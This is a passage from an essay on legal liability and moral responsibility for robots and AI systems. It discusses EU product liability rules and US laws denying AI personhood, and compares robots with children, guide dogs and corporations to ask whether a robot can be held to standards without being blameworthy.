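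This answers much of Matthias's worry about liability, because it drops the requirement that the manufacturer could foresee the particular act. If a delivery robot teaches itself to cut a blind corner and breaks a patient's wrist, the patient can claim against its maker by showing that the robot was less safe than people were entitled to expect. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided she shows that the presumed defect or link is likely. The directive still leaves some losses uncovered, because manufacturers can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving artificial intelligence easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

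In the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and hold humans and companies responsible for the harm these systems cause.

A legislature can decide who may own property, but it can't make a machine nonsentient by declaring it so. If a later machine could suffer, the declaration would be false. The liability rules don't need the declaration, because a manufacturer can be fully liable for a robot whether or not the robot feels anything, just as a farmer can be liable for damage done by cattle, which can feel.

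### Requiring good behaviour without blame

Boden and colleagues complain that Asimov's laws "insist that robots behave in certain ways, as if they were people". But their own second rule requires designers to make robots whose behaviour complies with the law, which makes sense only if there is a standard for what the robot does. The ways people treat children, animals and companies help to show when it is inconsistent to hold a robot to such a standard while denying that it is responsible.

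A rule can sensibly apply to someone who can follow it to some extent but isn't yet fit to answer for breaking it. A four-year-old should not hit his sister, and his parents tell him so and stop him if he tries, but they would be wrong to treat him like an adult who had committed an assault. English law doesn't hold any child under ten criminally responsible. One reason to scold the child is that scolding helps him become responsible later. Unless its makers plan for a delivery robot to become responsible, this reason for treating it as if it were to blame doesn't apply.

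Animals are a closer comparison in this respect, since a guide dog will never grow into a responsible adult. Its trainer still holds it to exact standards, such as stopping at kerbs, ignoring food on the pavement and refusing a command to walk into traffic. If the dog fails, the trainer corrects it or finds it other work, and any blame goes to a person who trained or handled it carelessly. But a trainer starts with a dog's existing temperament, whereas a manufacturer chooses much of what its robot is disposed to do. This is a good reason to expect more of the manufacturer than of a dog breeder, and it supports the British group's preference for the car register.

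Companies are the hardest case for the view that only a being with feelings can be responsible. Tesla is no more conscious than its cars, yet a jury found it at fault and ordered it to pay 200 million dollars in punitive damages. If Sparrow is right that a machine can't be punished because it can't suffer, it is unclear how the jury could punish Tesla.

A company seems to differ from a robot in that it contains people. Shareholders lose money, and managers who want to keep their jobs can read the verdict, understand the criticism and change the design. A fine on a hospital's delivery robot would affect none of the robot's decisions, and the hospital would end up paying. If a robot were built to own money and protect it, fines would change its behaviour as they change a company's. But this would only give people another way to control the robot, and wouldn't show that it deserved the fine.

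So people can require a robot to behave well and still deny that it is responsible, because the requirement can guide its design, programming and choice of actions without implying that it deserves blame when it fails. They are inconsistent if they deny that the robot is responsible and then use its decision as their own excuse. If Ruth's daughter asks the manufacturer why nobody told her about the fall, the company can accurately reply that "the robot decided to respect your mother's wishes", but that doesn't explain why the company left the decision to a robot that it says can't be held responsible.
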